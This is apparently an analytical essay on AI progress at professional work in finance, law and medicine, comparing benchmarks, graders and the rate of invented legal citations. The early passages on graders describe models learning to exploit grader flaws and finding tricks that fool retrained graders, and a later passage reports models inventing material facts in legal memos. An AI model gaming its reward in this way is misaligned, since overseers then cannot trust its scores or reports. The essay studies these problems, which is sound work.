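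Specialists graded only about 100 rewordings and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria. They checked the grader against the specialists' grades before using it. A program also scored whether the search had found a passage containing the answer, and the reward combined this score with the grader's.

Because the combined reward is graded, it can rank attempts even when they all fail. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time (0.9^8). Vanguard's reward gave the attempts different scores in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward. The search results improved by up to about 6%. But the training and test questions covered general knowledge, so the experiment shows a cheap way to build a verifier and leaves open whether it works on financial documents.

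Legal researchers are trying similar combinations. *LegalEvolver* (2026), a system that predicts court judgments, combines a reward for predicting the outcome correctly with rubric marks for each search the model makes in legal sources, so a lucky guess after poor research can't earn full marks. Past rulings give lawyers' work something like an answer key, but only for disputes that reached a court, and they don't show whether a client should have sued.

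The remaining approach is to have experts help build the grader. *LexReward* (2026) defines the qualities of good legal work, turns them into rubrics and examples of better and worse answers, and uses those to train a grader for reinforcement learning. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), finance experts write general guidance, which models use to produce a rubric for each question. Its marks agree with human grading, and analysts preferred its rubrics in a blind review, but the researchers did not test them as training rewards. That test matters because a grader can match experts on ordinary answers and still fail on the strange ones a model produces after weeks of training against that grader.

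Harvey's *training a legal agent with applied compute* describes how the legal AI company analysed its grader as part of training an open model on its own benchmark. Its partner, Applied Compute, warned that a capable model will learn to exploit any flaw in the grader.

Labs may never finish fixing the flaws in their graders. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who collected the tricks that fooled a grader and retrained it to reject them. Wrongly accepted answers fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the runs stopped collapsing. A new search then found tricks that fooled the retrained graders between 9% and 31% of the time. A lab that buys a grader for legal memos would probably have to keep paying lawyers to read its newest model's memos and find the bad ones that the grader accepts.

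## Finance: spreadsheet models, filings and pitch materials

A grader for finance work needs less ongoing expert checking than one for legal memos, because software can recalculate a workbook, compare a figure with a company's official filing and confirm that a balance sheet balances. Finance is also where the labs have spent most visibly, on former bankers and licensed data. Heavy spending and easy checking would both lead us to expect models to improve at finance, so a general rise in scores can't show which explanation is right. Finance is therefore the weakest of the three professions for testing whether investment drives progress.

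The pattern within finance is more informative. If progress depends on how easily work can be checked, every lab's models should improve more at finding figures and getting formulas right than at choosing assumptions. If it depends on investment, the gains should be largest at the lab that hired the bankers, and in the kinds of work those bankers did.

### OpenAI's own test and an outside one

Scores rose most steeply on OpenAI's internal test of spreadsheet tasks for a junior investment banker. The tasks include building a three-statement model of a Fortune 500 company, with proper formatting and citations, and modeling a leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, Parameter's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.4* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

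| Model | Release | Average score per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 59.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 68.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 87.3% | Parameter |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 88.5% | OpenAI |

The 88.5% average resembles a mean-criterion score, so it doesn't mean that a bank could use 88.5% of the workbooks. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the marking. OpenAI then stopped featuring the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead includes Big Finance Bench, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53%, and OpenAI's main results for GPT-6 Astra in September included no finance benchmark. With an average near 90%, the old test may have had too little room left to show progress.

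Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which was made outside the labs, tests the same kind of work. Finance experts wrote and reviewed 103 tasks that would each take a person at least five hours, and built a finished workbook for each. Vals AI ranks models on 51 private tasks, and each model does every task two ways. In template mode, the model fills in an empty copy of the expert's workbook, and its score is the share of cells that match the original. In scratch mode, the model builds the workbook from nothing, and an AI grader marks it against a rubric.

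The table compares an early 2026 model from each lab with one that Vals AI had tested by 20 October.

| Lab | Models | Overall | Template mode | Scratch mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 | 63.7% to 75.9% | 60.4% to 81.4% | 67.0% to 70.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6% to 75.2% | 47.2% to 79.6% | 57.7% to 70.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 64.5% to 71.7% | 61.8% to 74.8% | 66.8% to 69.1% |

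At all three labs, the template score rose more than twice as much as the scratch score. The verifiability explanation predicts this, because a template fixes the layout in advance and a program can mark the result. The AI grader may also have lowered the scratch scores by rejecting good work. Vals AI has since replaced that grader with a newer model, in a version of the test whose scores may differ.

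The scratch rubric has three kinds of check. A numerical check might require that one group of customers brought in $24,640 by a certain date. A formula check tests whether a cell draws on the right inputs, and a presentation check covers conventions such as blue type for numbers entered by hand. GPT-6 Astra passed 89% of the formula checks and 87% of the presentation checks but only 60% of the numerical ones. Vals AI explains that a formula can point to the right cells and still give the wrong answer if one of those cells is wrong.

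GPT-6 Astra was also the model that OpenAI gave targeted training for professional work. It scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both formulas and presentation but no higher on numbers, and its overall score was slightly lower (71.7% against 72.3%). The training seems to have made the workbooks tidier without making them more correct.

Some models have improved on the Excel test nearly as fast as models did at coding. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored 26.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, released by early September, scored 72.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, the best score rose from about a quarter to four-fifths in eight months. But SWE-bench Pro gives credit only for complete solutions, while the Excel test gives partial credit, and Vals AI warns that even a high score on it means "substantial but incomplete work".

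Claude Fable 5.1 led the October ranking with 76.7%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, led the cross-industry index in Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* with 71.31% on 16 November. That index combines finance with other fields, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 is better at finance than Fable 5.1.

### Finding a figure and building on it

Another Vals AI test has questions about the reports that public companies file with US regulators. One question is how much Netflix's share buybacks changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert found the two annual reports, located the share totals and calculated a 79% fall.

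Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) has 537 such questions, which Vals AI wrote with Stanford researchers, a large international bank and other industry experts. Finance specialists later checked the questions. GPT-5.2 graded each answer three times, and the most common verdict counted. OpenAI's o3 led an earlier version with 48.3%, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 with 64.4%. Vals AI revised the questions and the grading between the two results, so the 16-point gain in about a year is approximate.

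The scores fell when Vals AI made the test harder. Its *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 questions, stricter rounding rules and a jury of three AI models from different labs. An answer gets nothing if it misses a fact that experts marked as essential. On 9 June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.9%. No model answered more than about 46% of the questions perfectly. These scores can't be added to the version 1 series because the questions and the marking both changed.

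Version 2 does score different kinds of work separately.

| Type of question | Best score |
|---|---|
| Summarizing filings, simple calculations, comparing results with forecasts | Over 70% |
| Changes in what a company discloses, movements in its share price | Mid-60s |
| Adjusted profits, valuations of similar companies | 45% to 50% |
| Prices paid in past takeovers, financial models | 23% or less |

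Vals AI wrote every question to have a single correct answer, so the hardest questions are as checkable as the easiest, even though the order seems to run from work that is easy to check to work that needs judgement. The hardest questions are difficult partly because they are long. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get every step of a 30-step question right only 21% of the time (0.95^30). Scoring also matters. On the Excel test, which gives partial credit, Claude Fable 5 earned 66% for buyout models and 69% for discounted cash flow models.

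Even a question with one official answer can be open to argument. A sample question from Vals AI asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates when they spend too little of their premiums on care. The model answered that Centene owed nothing if treated as a single company, but had paid rebates on some plans, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. The model lost marks because the answer key required it to say that Centene owed no rebate in either year. If the model's sources were right, its answer was more precise than the key.

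Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) comes closer to testing judgement because its tasks depend on interpreting spreadsheets and documents. The 80 tasks cover weather data and government budgets as well as company valuations. Each model tries every task five times, and the headline score is the share of tasks it gets right all five times. Claude Opus 5 led with 54% in August 2026.

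GPT-5.5 was right on 66% of single attempts and solved 50% of the tasks all five times. If its mistakes had been random, it would have solved only about 13% of the tasks all five times (0.66^5). It must be reliable on some tasks and usually wrong on others, so rerunning a task and comparing answers could miss many of its errors.

Artificial Analysis also sorted 1,567 failed attempts by what went wrong. In 57% of them, the model settled on a wrong source or interpretation early and kept to it. Senior analysts look for this kind of error first. But the questions have known answers, so a lab could train against the error if it paid for enough such questions.

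*MBABench* (2026) tests AI models on tasks from two spreadsheet-modelling competitions and a training course for bankers, and uses an AI model to grade the results. The tasks range in difficulty from 1 to 5, and the most difficult are hard even for experienced modellers. *BankerToolBench* (2026) covers whole assignments for junior bankers, including 18 discounted cash flow models and 15 buyout or credit models. A single task can take up to 539 calls to the AI model. *BankerToolBench* also includes a reinforcement-learning environment and a verifier, so it could be used to train models as well as test them.

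### A buyout model, mistake by mistake

A leveraged-buyout model illustrates the limits of automatic checking. Suppose an investment firm pays $1 billion for a company with annual earnings of $100 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). The firm puts in $400 million of its own money and borrows $600 million at 8% interest. Over five years the company repays $250 million of the debt, and its EBITDA grows to $130 million. The firm then sells it for ten times EBITDA, the same multiple it paid.

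An agent would build the model in four steps:

1. It lists where the money comes from and where it goes. The two totals must match.
2. It forecasts the company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow.
3. It works out how much cash is left each year to repay debt, and how much interest the remaining debt costs.
4. It calculates the firm's return. The sale brings in $1.3 billion, of which $350 million repays the remaining debt and $950 million goes to the firm. Turning $400 million into $950 million over five years is a return of 18.9% a year ((950 ÷ 400)^(1/5) − 1).

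If the firm requires 20%, it should turn the deal down. The table shows how four mistakes would change the reported return (ignoring tax).

| Mistake | Return the model reports | Correct return | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding repayments to the debt instead of subtracting them | 2.4% | 18.9% | A program, because the balance sheet no longer balances |
| Typing 6% for the interest rate instead of 8% | 20.3% | 18.9% | A program that has the loan terms or an expert's finished model |
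| Accepting $15 million of yearly costs as one-offs | 18.9% | 12.6% | A banker who reads several years of accounts |
| Assuming a sale at eleven times EBITDA instead of ten | 22.0% | Unknown until the sale | A banker can challenge it, but nobody can prove it wrong |

Adding a debt repayment to the debt instead of subtracting it is an easy mistake to find, because the balance sheet no longer balances. If a company repays $30 million in the first year, the balance sheet will be out by $60 million, twice the repayment. IB-bench, a small independent benchmark, has a similar task, in which an AI is given a buyout model of Dave & Buster's with one error that puts the balance sheet out of balance. The instructions advise checking how the gap changes from year to year. A constant gap suggests a mistyped number, and a growing one suggests a faulty formula.

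The wrong interest rate passes that check and does more harm, because it lifts the return above 20% and would lead the firm to buy. To catch it, a lab needs an answer key, such as Vals AI's finished workbooks, which experts wrote. A lab that pays for such keys is clearly buying a verifier.

The third mistake is harder to catch with an automated check. Sellers often present an "adjusted" EBITDA that leaves out costs they call exceptional. This company has paid for a reorganization every year, so its real EBITDA is $85 million and the buyer is paying nearly twelve times earnings. A program that checks the $100 million against the seller's document will find a match. ChatGPT for Financial Services lets a banker open the notes behind an adjusted figure and see which costs the company excluded, but OpenAI leaves the banker to decide how to use the figure in a valuation. A lab could train a model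 to spot the problem by having bankers mark known cases in old accounts. This would be expensive, but it would usually be clear whether a case contained the mistake.

No such key exists for the multiple at the time of sale, which depends on markets five years away. Records of past buyouts could show which assumptions were too optimistic, but the investment firms hold most of those records. Vals AI's Excel tasks largely avoid this problem by supplying the inputs, so they test for the first two mistakes much more than the last two. None of the finance tests described here scores the choice of assumptions separately.

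Buyout models were still among the weakest categories on the Excel test, with a best score of 70%. Vals AI attributes this to their long chain of linked calculations, in which an early error carries into the later steps.

### Slides that look right

Pitch materials are the documents bankers use to win clients, such as slides that describe a company or list its possible buyers. They are harder to check than spreadsheets because much of their quality depends on layout, emphasis and tone. If the verifiability explanation is right, progress should be slower here.

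The best recent figures come from Model ML, which sells AI software to financial firms and tests new models to decide which to use for each job. In September 2026 it scored GPT-6 Astra at 80.88 for making PowerPoint slides and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.25. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.79 but cost nearly three times as much per task as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's clearest advantage was on open-ended design work, where the model chose the composition. On financial calculations, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored between 92 and 94.

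Model ML did not explain who marked the slides or how. It placed GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in all five categories, while Vals AI's Excel ranking put Fable 5.1 five points ahead. The two companies used different tasks and may have given the models different instructions.

Better slides support the investment explanation, because OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra for professional work and slide quality has no automatic test. But a lab can still measure which slides people prefer by asking them to choose between two. OpenAI had done this by March, when evaluators preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to an earlier model's 68% of the time, as Parameter reported. It may therefore be easier to train a model to make slides people like than to produce a sound valuation.

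*SpreadsheetArena* (2026) shows the risk of relying on such preferences. People voted on pairs of spreadsheets, and simple features significantly influenced which models ranked higher. The study measured features such as the variety of formatting and the number of sheets, filled cells and formulas, and which of them mattered depended on the field. A lab that trained on these votes would partly teach its model to produce larger or more decorated workbooks, and a banker in a hurry might not notice that the numbers were no better.

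### What banks have reported

There is little evidence from the banks, and most of it comes through the companies that sell the tools. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quoted John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, who reported "a clear step forward in trading intuition evaluations" over GPT-5.6 Sol. Trading intuition is hard to check, so this would be valuable evidence if Jane Street published the tests. Morgan Stanley's statement for the launch of ChatGPT for Financial Services described how the bank and OpenAI would work together but gave no results.

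An OpenAI customer story about Model ML reports that, on Model ML's own benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) per workbook than Claude Opus 5 in an Excel workflow. Both companies benefit from the claim, and the figure concerns the cost of producing a workbook, not its accuracy or the time it saves a banker. City A.M.'s *‘It probably could do my job’* reported junior analysts' first impressions of GPT-5.2, but these were reactions to a launch and are better evidence of the mood in banks than of the work.

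None of these accounts compares similar teams with and without the tools, and none measures errors. The possible saving is large. Claude Fable 5.1 produced each workbook on the Excel test in about half an hour for $16, while an expert working five hours at Project Mercury's rate would cost $750. But the model's workbooks lost roughly a quarter of the marks, and they don't show where the errors are, so a banker would have to look for them. At the same hourly rate, three hours of checking would reduce the saving to about $280, and five hours would eliminate it.

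### What the dates can show

Project Mercury, an OpenAI programme in which former bankers build spreadsheets, became public in October 2025. OpenAI's banking score rose 28 points between GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. ThinkAdvisor's *OpenAI Releases New Financial Services Tools Rivaling Anthropic* (2026) describes the new financial analysis products released with GPT-5.4. The timing is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the bankers' work over the winter.

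It is still weak evidence. The programme was already running when the series began, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The test also closely resembles what the contractors were building, down to the formatting. OpenAI has said outside experts help it improve and evaluate its models. If people from the same group wrote the practice tasks and the test, the score may overstate the progress.

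The outside scores suggest this may have happened. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on OpenAI's test but 64.5% on Vals AI's Excel test, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 63.6%. Only OpenAI is known to have run a programme like Project Mercury, yet its model scored about the same as its rivals on the Vals test. Possibly, progress in finance was mostly spillover from general improvement. Anthropic and Google may also have quietly bought similar work, since Mercor counts all three labs among its top customers.

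Models could also do some of this work before the push became visible. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered nearly half of Vals AI's original questions about filings, months before Project Mercury became public and before Anthropic released its first finance product. General training had evidently taught models a good deal about reading company accounts.

Comparing common and unusual tasks avoids some of the problems with dates. Six of the seven categories on the Excel test cover standard banking work, such as buyouts and mergers. The seventh covers less common financial models, such as a 13-week cash forecast for a company in trouble or the financing of a power plant. Vals AI included it to test whether AI models had learned general principles. If targeted training explains the gains, the standard categories should have improved more than the seventh. The table uses the same pairs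 of AI models as before.

| Lab | Average gain in the six standard categories | Gain in the unusual category |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 points | 17 points |
| Google | 21 points | 31 points |
| OpenAI | 9 points | 5-point loss |

OpenAI's result fits the investment explanation. Anthropic's and Google's models improved more on the unusual work, which points to general progress, unless those labs bought unusual tasks too. But each of the seven categories has only about seven of the 51 tasks, so one badly failed workbook could move a category's score by ten points or more. The ranking also dates from only six weeks after OpenAI announced that it would train on licensed financial data, which was probably too early to show any effect.

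## Law: research, drafting and invented citations

Software can check a banker's workbook against an expert's finished copy, but it has nothing similar to check a legal argument against. The labs have also disclosed less training aimed at law than at finance or medicine. Legal argument should therefore improve slowly whether progress depends on investment or on how easily the work can be verified. Citations are easy to check, so if verifiability decides which abilities improve, invented cases should have become rare quickly, whatever the labs spent on law.

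### A partner's request and 57 checks

Much of the evidence comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes its instructions as short requests from a partner to an associate, averaging about fifty words. In one task, the partner wants a memo on change-of-control clauses for a fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. These clauses let the other side of a contract end or alter it if the company is sold.

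The model receives eight important contracts mixed in with documents that may not matter, such as an annual report. It has to work out which files are relevant and write a memo that rates each risk and recommends what to do. An AI judge then marks the memo against 57 pass/fail criteria, which cover nine legal issues that the task's writers planted in the files. For example, the memo must state that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after the sale, and it must add up the total financial exposure. The model completes the task only if the memo meets all 57 criteria.

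The public set has about 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law and more than 75,000 criteria. The task writers plant the issues, so they know in advance what a good memo must find, which makes this work easier to check than most legal work. It is harder to write a checklist for how well the memo is argued. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* that lawyers don't even have an accepted measure of what makes a contract good.

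### Why one model scored 13.3%, 16.9% and 92.0%

In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave two sets of LAB results for its new model. Harvey tested Claude Fable 5 on its private, held-out tasks, and the model scored 13.3%, the best score at the time. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, on 1,235 of the public tasks. It completed 16.9% of them and met 92.0% of the criteria on average.

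The 13.3% and the 16.9% are both all-pass scores, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The held-out set has 120 tasks, so 13.3% is 16 tasks, and passing four more would have brought Fable 5 to 16.7%. Anthropic also gave the model two tools instead of Harvey's six and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, whereas Harvey averaged verdicts from several families of models, according to its *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*.

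The 92.0% is a mean-criterion score. The table shows how much lower the all-pass score would be on rubrics of different lengths if a model met each criterion independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 20 | All of 40 | All of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| 96% | 44% | 20% | 10% |
| 98% | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 57% |

Mythos 5 met every criterion on 16.9% of the tasks Anthropic ran, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some tasks. If they were independent, it would have met every criterion only about 1% of the time, since the median task has 56 criteria. Even on the shortest task, which has 23, a model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet them all only 15% of the time.

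The rubrics partly explain the clusters. Each planted issue in the Crestview task carries four to nine criteria, so a model can meet or fail six at once depending on whether it finds one contract. Some tasks are also easier than others. On the tasks it failed, Mythos 5 still met about 90% of the criteria, missing about five on a task of typical length.

The bottom row of the table also shows a weakness of all-pass scoring. If a judge wrongly rejects one good item in a hundred, a perfect memo with 56 criteria will pass only 57% of the time. Bad criteria can also make good answers fail. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports that Harvey later removed 17 impossible criteria from its 120 held-out tasks. No answer could have passed a task that contained one.

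### Which score a lawyer needs

Grupen and colleagues defend the stricter score by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because the two it misses could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes.

Omissions are also hard to find. A lawyer can check a wrong figure against the contract that the memo cites, but will notice a missing contract only by reading the whole data room, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. The all-pass score is therefore more useful to a law firm deciding whether to hand over a task, while the mean-criterion score is more useful to a lawyer who will read the documents anyway and wants a first draft. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) suggests that models are already very useful in this second case, where an experienced lawyer supervises them, and don't need to reach 99.9%.

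Progress looks different depending on the score used. On the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' independent version of the test, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, met 90.6% of the criteria, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, met 93.8%. By that measure, legal work looks nearly solved. The all-pass score rose from 8.6% to 15.0% over the same two months, so the models still failed most tasks but were improving quickly.

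Claude Opus 4.7 led Harvey's first ranking with an all-pass score of 7.1%, and Fable 5 later reached 13.3%. By 19 November Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.1% on Vals AI's version, which isn't strictly comparable because it uses repaired tasks. The best legal models have therefore only just reached about a quarter, the level at which coding models began their eight-month climb on SWE-bench Pro.

Not every lab's models improved. Claude Fable 5.2, released five months after Fable 5, completed only 5.0% of the tasks in Vals AI's November ranking.

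Older tests of law have the opposite problem. On Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a set of short legal reasoning questions, the best model scored 88.6% in October 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, still ranked fourth. A lab could cite these results as proof either that AI had mastered legal reasoning or that progress had stopped.

Targeted training seems to raise the all-pass score. Harvey trained an open model, Kimi K3, on a mixture of synthetic, public and expert-made legal data. The trained model, Harvey Tenet, completed almost twice as many held-out LAB tasks, a gain of 9 points, but gained only 2 points on LAB's contract tasks. Harvey wrote the test and has an interest in the result. It also improved the software around the model, so training may not account for the whole gain. The result still fits the combined view that money helps most when it buys a way to check the work. Grupen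 and colleagues intended each LAB criterion to be usable as a reward in training.

### Research questions with agreed answers

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* has narrower questions about US law. In one, a Virginia freight company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the freight company stops paying. It has no right to stop, because state law makes the payments on this kind of lease unconditional once the customer accepts the goods.

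Practising lawyers wrote the questions, model answers and rubrics. The rubrics average about nine items and list only what a correct answer must include. The main measure is again the all-pass score because, in Vals AI's view, a partly correct legal answer that seems sound but leaves out a critical point can be more dangerous than a wrong one.

The table shows the same pairs of models as the earlier comparison of finance scores, with their results on Vals AI's Excel test.

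| Lab | Models | Legal research (all-pass) | Excel test (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 | 38.5% to 50.5% | 63.7% to 75.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 20.7% to 54.8% | 52.6% to 75.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% to 39.4% | 64.5% to 71.7% |

Only OpenAI's models improved more slowly in law than in finance, the pattern the investment explanation predicts. Anthropic's models gained 12 points on both tests, and Google's gained more in law. One test is pass/fail and the other gives partial credit, so their points aren't equivalent, and Anthropic's equal gains may be a coincidence. But Google's 34-point gain in legal research more likely came from general improvement than from a push into law, since nobody has reported such a push.

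In September 2026, OpenAI launched Astra for Law, which adds a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis to GPT-6 Astra without changing the model. On 200 questions from Vals AI's private validation set, Astra for Law was fully correct 54% of the time, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search, according to *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026). These are OpenAI's own results. If they hold up, the legal index and instructions gave OpenAI about as large a gain as a new generation of models gave Anthropic.

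The hardest questions in the benchmark, and the closest to legal judgement, were those where authorities conflict, for example because courts in different states disagree. The models that Vals AI compared by type of question passed 20.7% of these and 28.4% of all questions, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. Scores on these questions have still improved, rising from 33% to 40% between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the overall score rose from 38.5% to 43.8%.

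That doesn't count against the verifiability explanation, because these questions, like Vals AI's on finance, have agreed answers and are easy to mark. A fairer test would use questions on which the lawyers disagreed.

### Comparisons with lawyers and law students

These leaderboards list only AI models, so they can't show whether a human associate would meet all 56 criteria on a typical LAB task. Vals AI ran two studies in 2025 that included people. The earlier one compared five legal AI tools with lawyers from Cognia Law, a legal services provider, on seven tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that Harvey's tool performed best.

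The later study, published that October, covered only legal research. A US law firm supplied lawyers with research experience, who worked without generative AI and answered the same questions as ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that law firms and academics marked the answers blind. They judged whether each answer was correct, supported by its citations and easy to understand.

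All four AI tools scored higher than the lawyers across 200 questions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. The tools struggled with questions involving several jurisdictions, and later models showed the same weakness on conflicting authorities. ChatGPT did well despite not being built for legal work, which again suggests that general ability explains much of the result.

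The companies that took part may not be typical. At least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published*. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published results will make legal AI look better than it is.

A benchmark also can't show what happens when a person uses the tool. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and co-authors, tested this by having upper-level law students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal product called Vincent AI, or no AI. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources before it answers.

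Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Students who used o1-preview analysed problems in more depth, but their work contained some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. The trial tested students on set exercises, so the gains for a practising lawyer with a real client could be smaller. o1-preview is a 2024 model, far weaker than those on the LAB leaderboards.

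### Invented citations

A database lookup exposes an invented case in seconds, but someone has to read a real case to see whether it supports the lawyer's point. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research tools, warns that pass/fail criteria may miss real cases that are misused. Invented cases should therefore disappear well before misused ones.

Error rates used to be high even in products built for lawyers. Guha and colleagues describe an academic study in which a Thomson Reuters research tool, marketed as avoiding hallucinations (made-up or unsupported statements), hallucinated on 33% of queries. The company responded that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. The two tests probably used different kinds of questions, but outsiders could not check because the company's questions were not public.

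The newest figures by model come from Artificial Analysis, whose version of LAB compares every memo with the documents the model received. A memo with even one material invention, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, gets no credit for that task. The check covers facts in the client's files rather than case citations, but the skill is similar because the model must not state anything its sources don't contain.

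| Model (highest effort setting) | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | All-pass score after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

OpenAI's models now invent a material fact about once in 15 to 35 tasks, which fits what the verifiability explanation predicts. But Claude Fable 5.2 does so in roughly three tasks out of four, assuming the inventions are spread evenly, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averages more than one per task. Every lab could easily run the same check, so the gap suggests, as chess did, that a good verifier helps only a lab that decides to use it. However, OpenAI has not explained how its models came to invent so little.

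Muse Spark 1.3 met the highest share of criteria in the table but also invented the most. Similarly, the model trained on medical rubrics gave more complete but less accurate answers. Artificial Analysis added its hallucination check because Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affected which work legal professionals preferred.

Guha and colleagues cite more than 120 documented court cases involving citations or law that AI had fabricated. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred by the end of 2025.

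The number of court filings with invented citations can rise while the models' error rate falls, because it also depends on how much lawyers use AI and how carefully they check its work. In a hypothetical example, lawyers draft 10,000 documents with AI in one year. An invented case appears in 5% of them, and the lawyers catch 80% of those, so 100 faulty documents reach a court. Two years later, better models invent a case in only 1% of documents, but lawyers draft 200,000. If they still catch 80% of the faulty ones, 400 reach a court. If they have come to trust the models and catch only 60%, 800 do.

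Judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so they catch more of them. The number caught in court is therefore a poor measure of the models' accuracy, though it is a reasonable measure of the harm. It also shows that some lawyers don't check their citations, even though looking up a case takes less than a minute.

### Who makes the tests

Guha and colleagues argue in PNAS that legal AI is "illegible", meaning the public has little reliable information about how well the products work. Their examples show how companies can exploit this. In one, the legal AI company Paxton announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The test asked whether one case had explicitly overruled another, a task so easy that programs that just count words score almost perfectly.

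They propose several ways to produce better information, depending on the budget. The most ambitious would copy the US government's long-running tests of face recognition software. An industry consortium would cost less, and research grants could pay for narrower studies.

Much has changed since the journal accepted the paper in October 2025. LAB is public, and Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both run it on private tasks that Harvey supplies. This split addresses a trade-off that Guha and colleagues describe, in which open tests let outsiders find mistakes but also let developers train on the questions. Thomson Reuters (2026) presents its own benchmark, CoCoBench, as a check on whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it.

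These tests mostly rank the underlying models, though, and lawyers usually buy products built on them. Astra for Law shows how far a product's results can differ from its model's. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) advertises the product's first place on Artificial Analysis's ranking, where it failed almost four in five tasks.

Harvey also has conflicts of interest. It writes LAB's tasks and rubrics and trains its own model to do better on them. Riley names it as a customer for Astra for Law, the system at the top of one of LAB's rankings. Grupen and colleagues thank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for contributing to the benchmark and related research. A test run by courts, bar associations or a government agency would avoid most of these conflicts, but somebody would have to pay lawyers to write new questions each time the old ones leaked.

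## Medicine: health benchmarks and trials in care

Medical advice can be judged by whether the patient gets better, a result that everyone accepts and that legal advice usually lacks. But that result may take months to appear, and it depends on the illness and the treatment as well as the advice. Labs therefore test their models mainly against doctors' opinions of written answers, and only a few trials have tested the answers in clinics and homes.

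The oldest tests are exams that a program can mark. MedQA, for example, has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM, a model adapted for medicine, scored 67.2% on it at the end of 2022. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a model called Darwin reached 100% in September. The verifiability explanation predicts this kind of progress on questions with an answer key. But patients don't ask multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI built its own benchmark to get closer to what they do ask.

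### How HealthBench marks an answer

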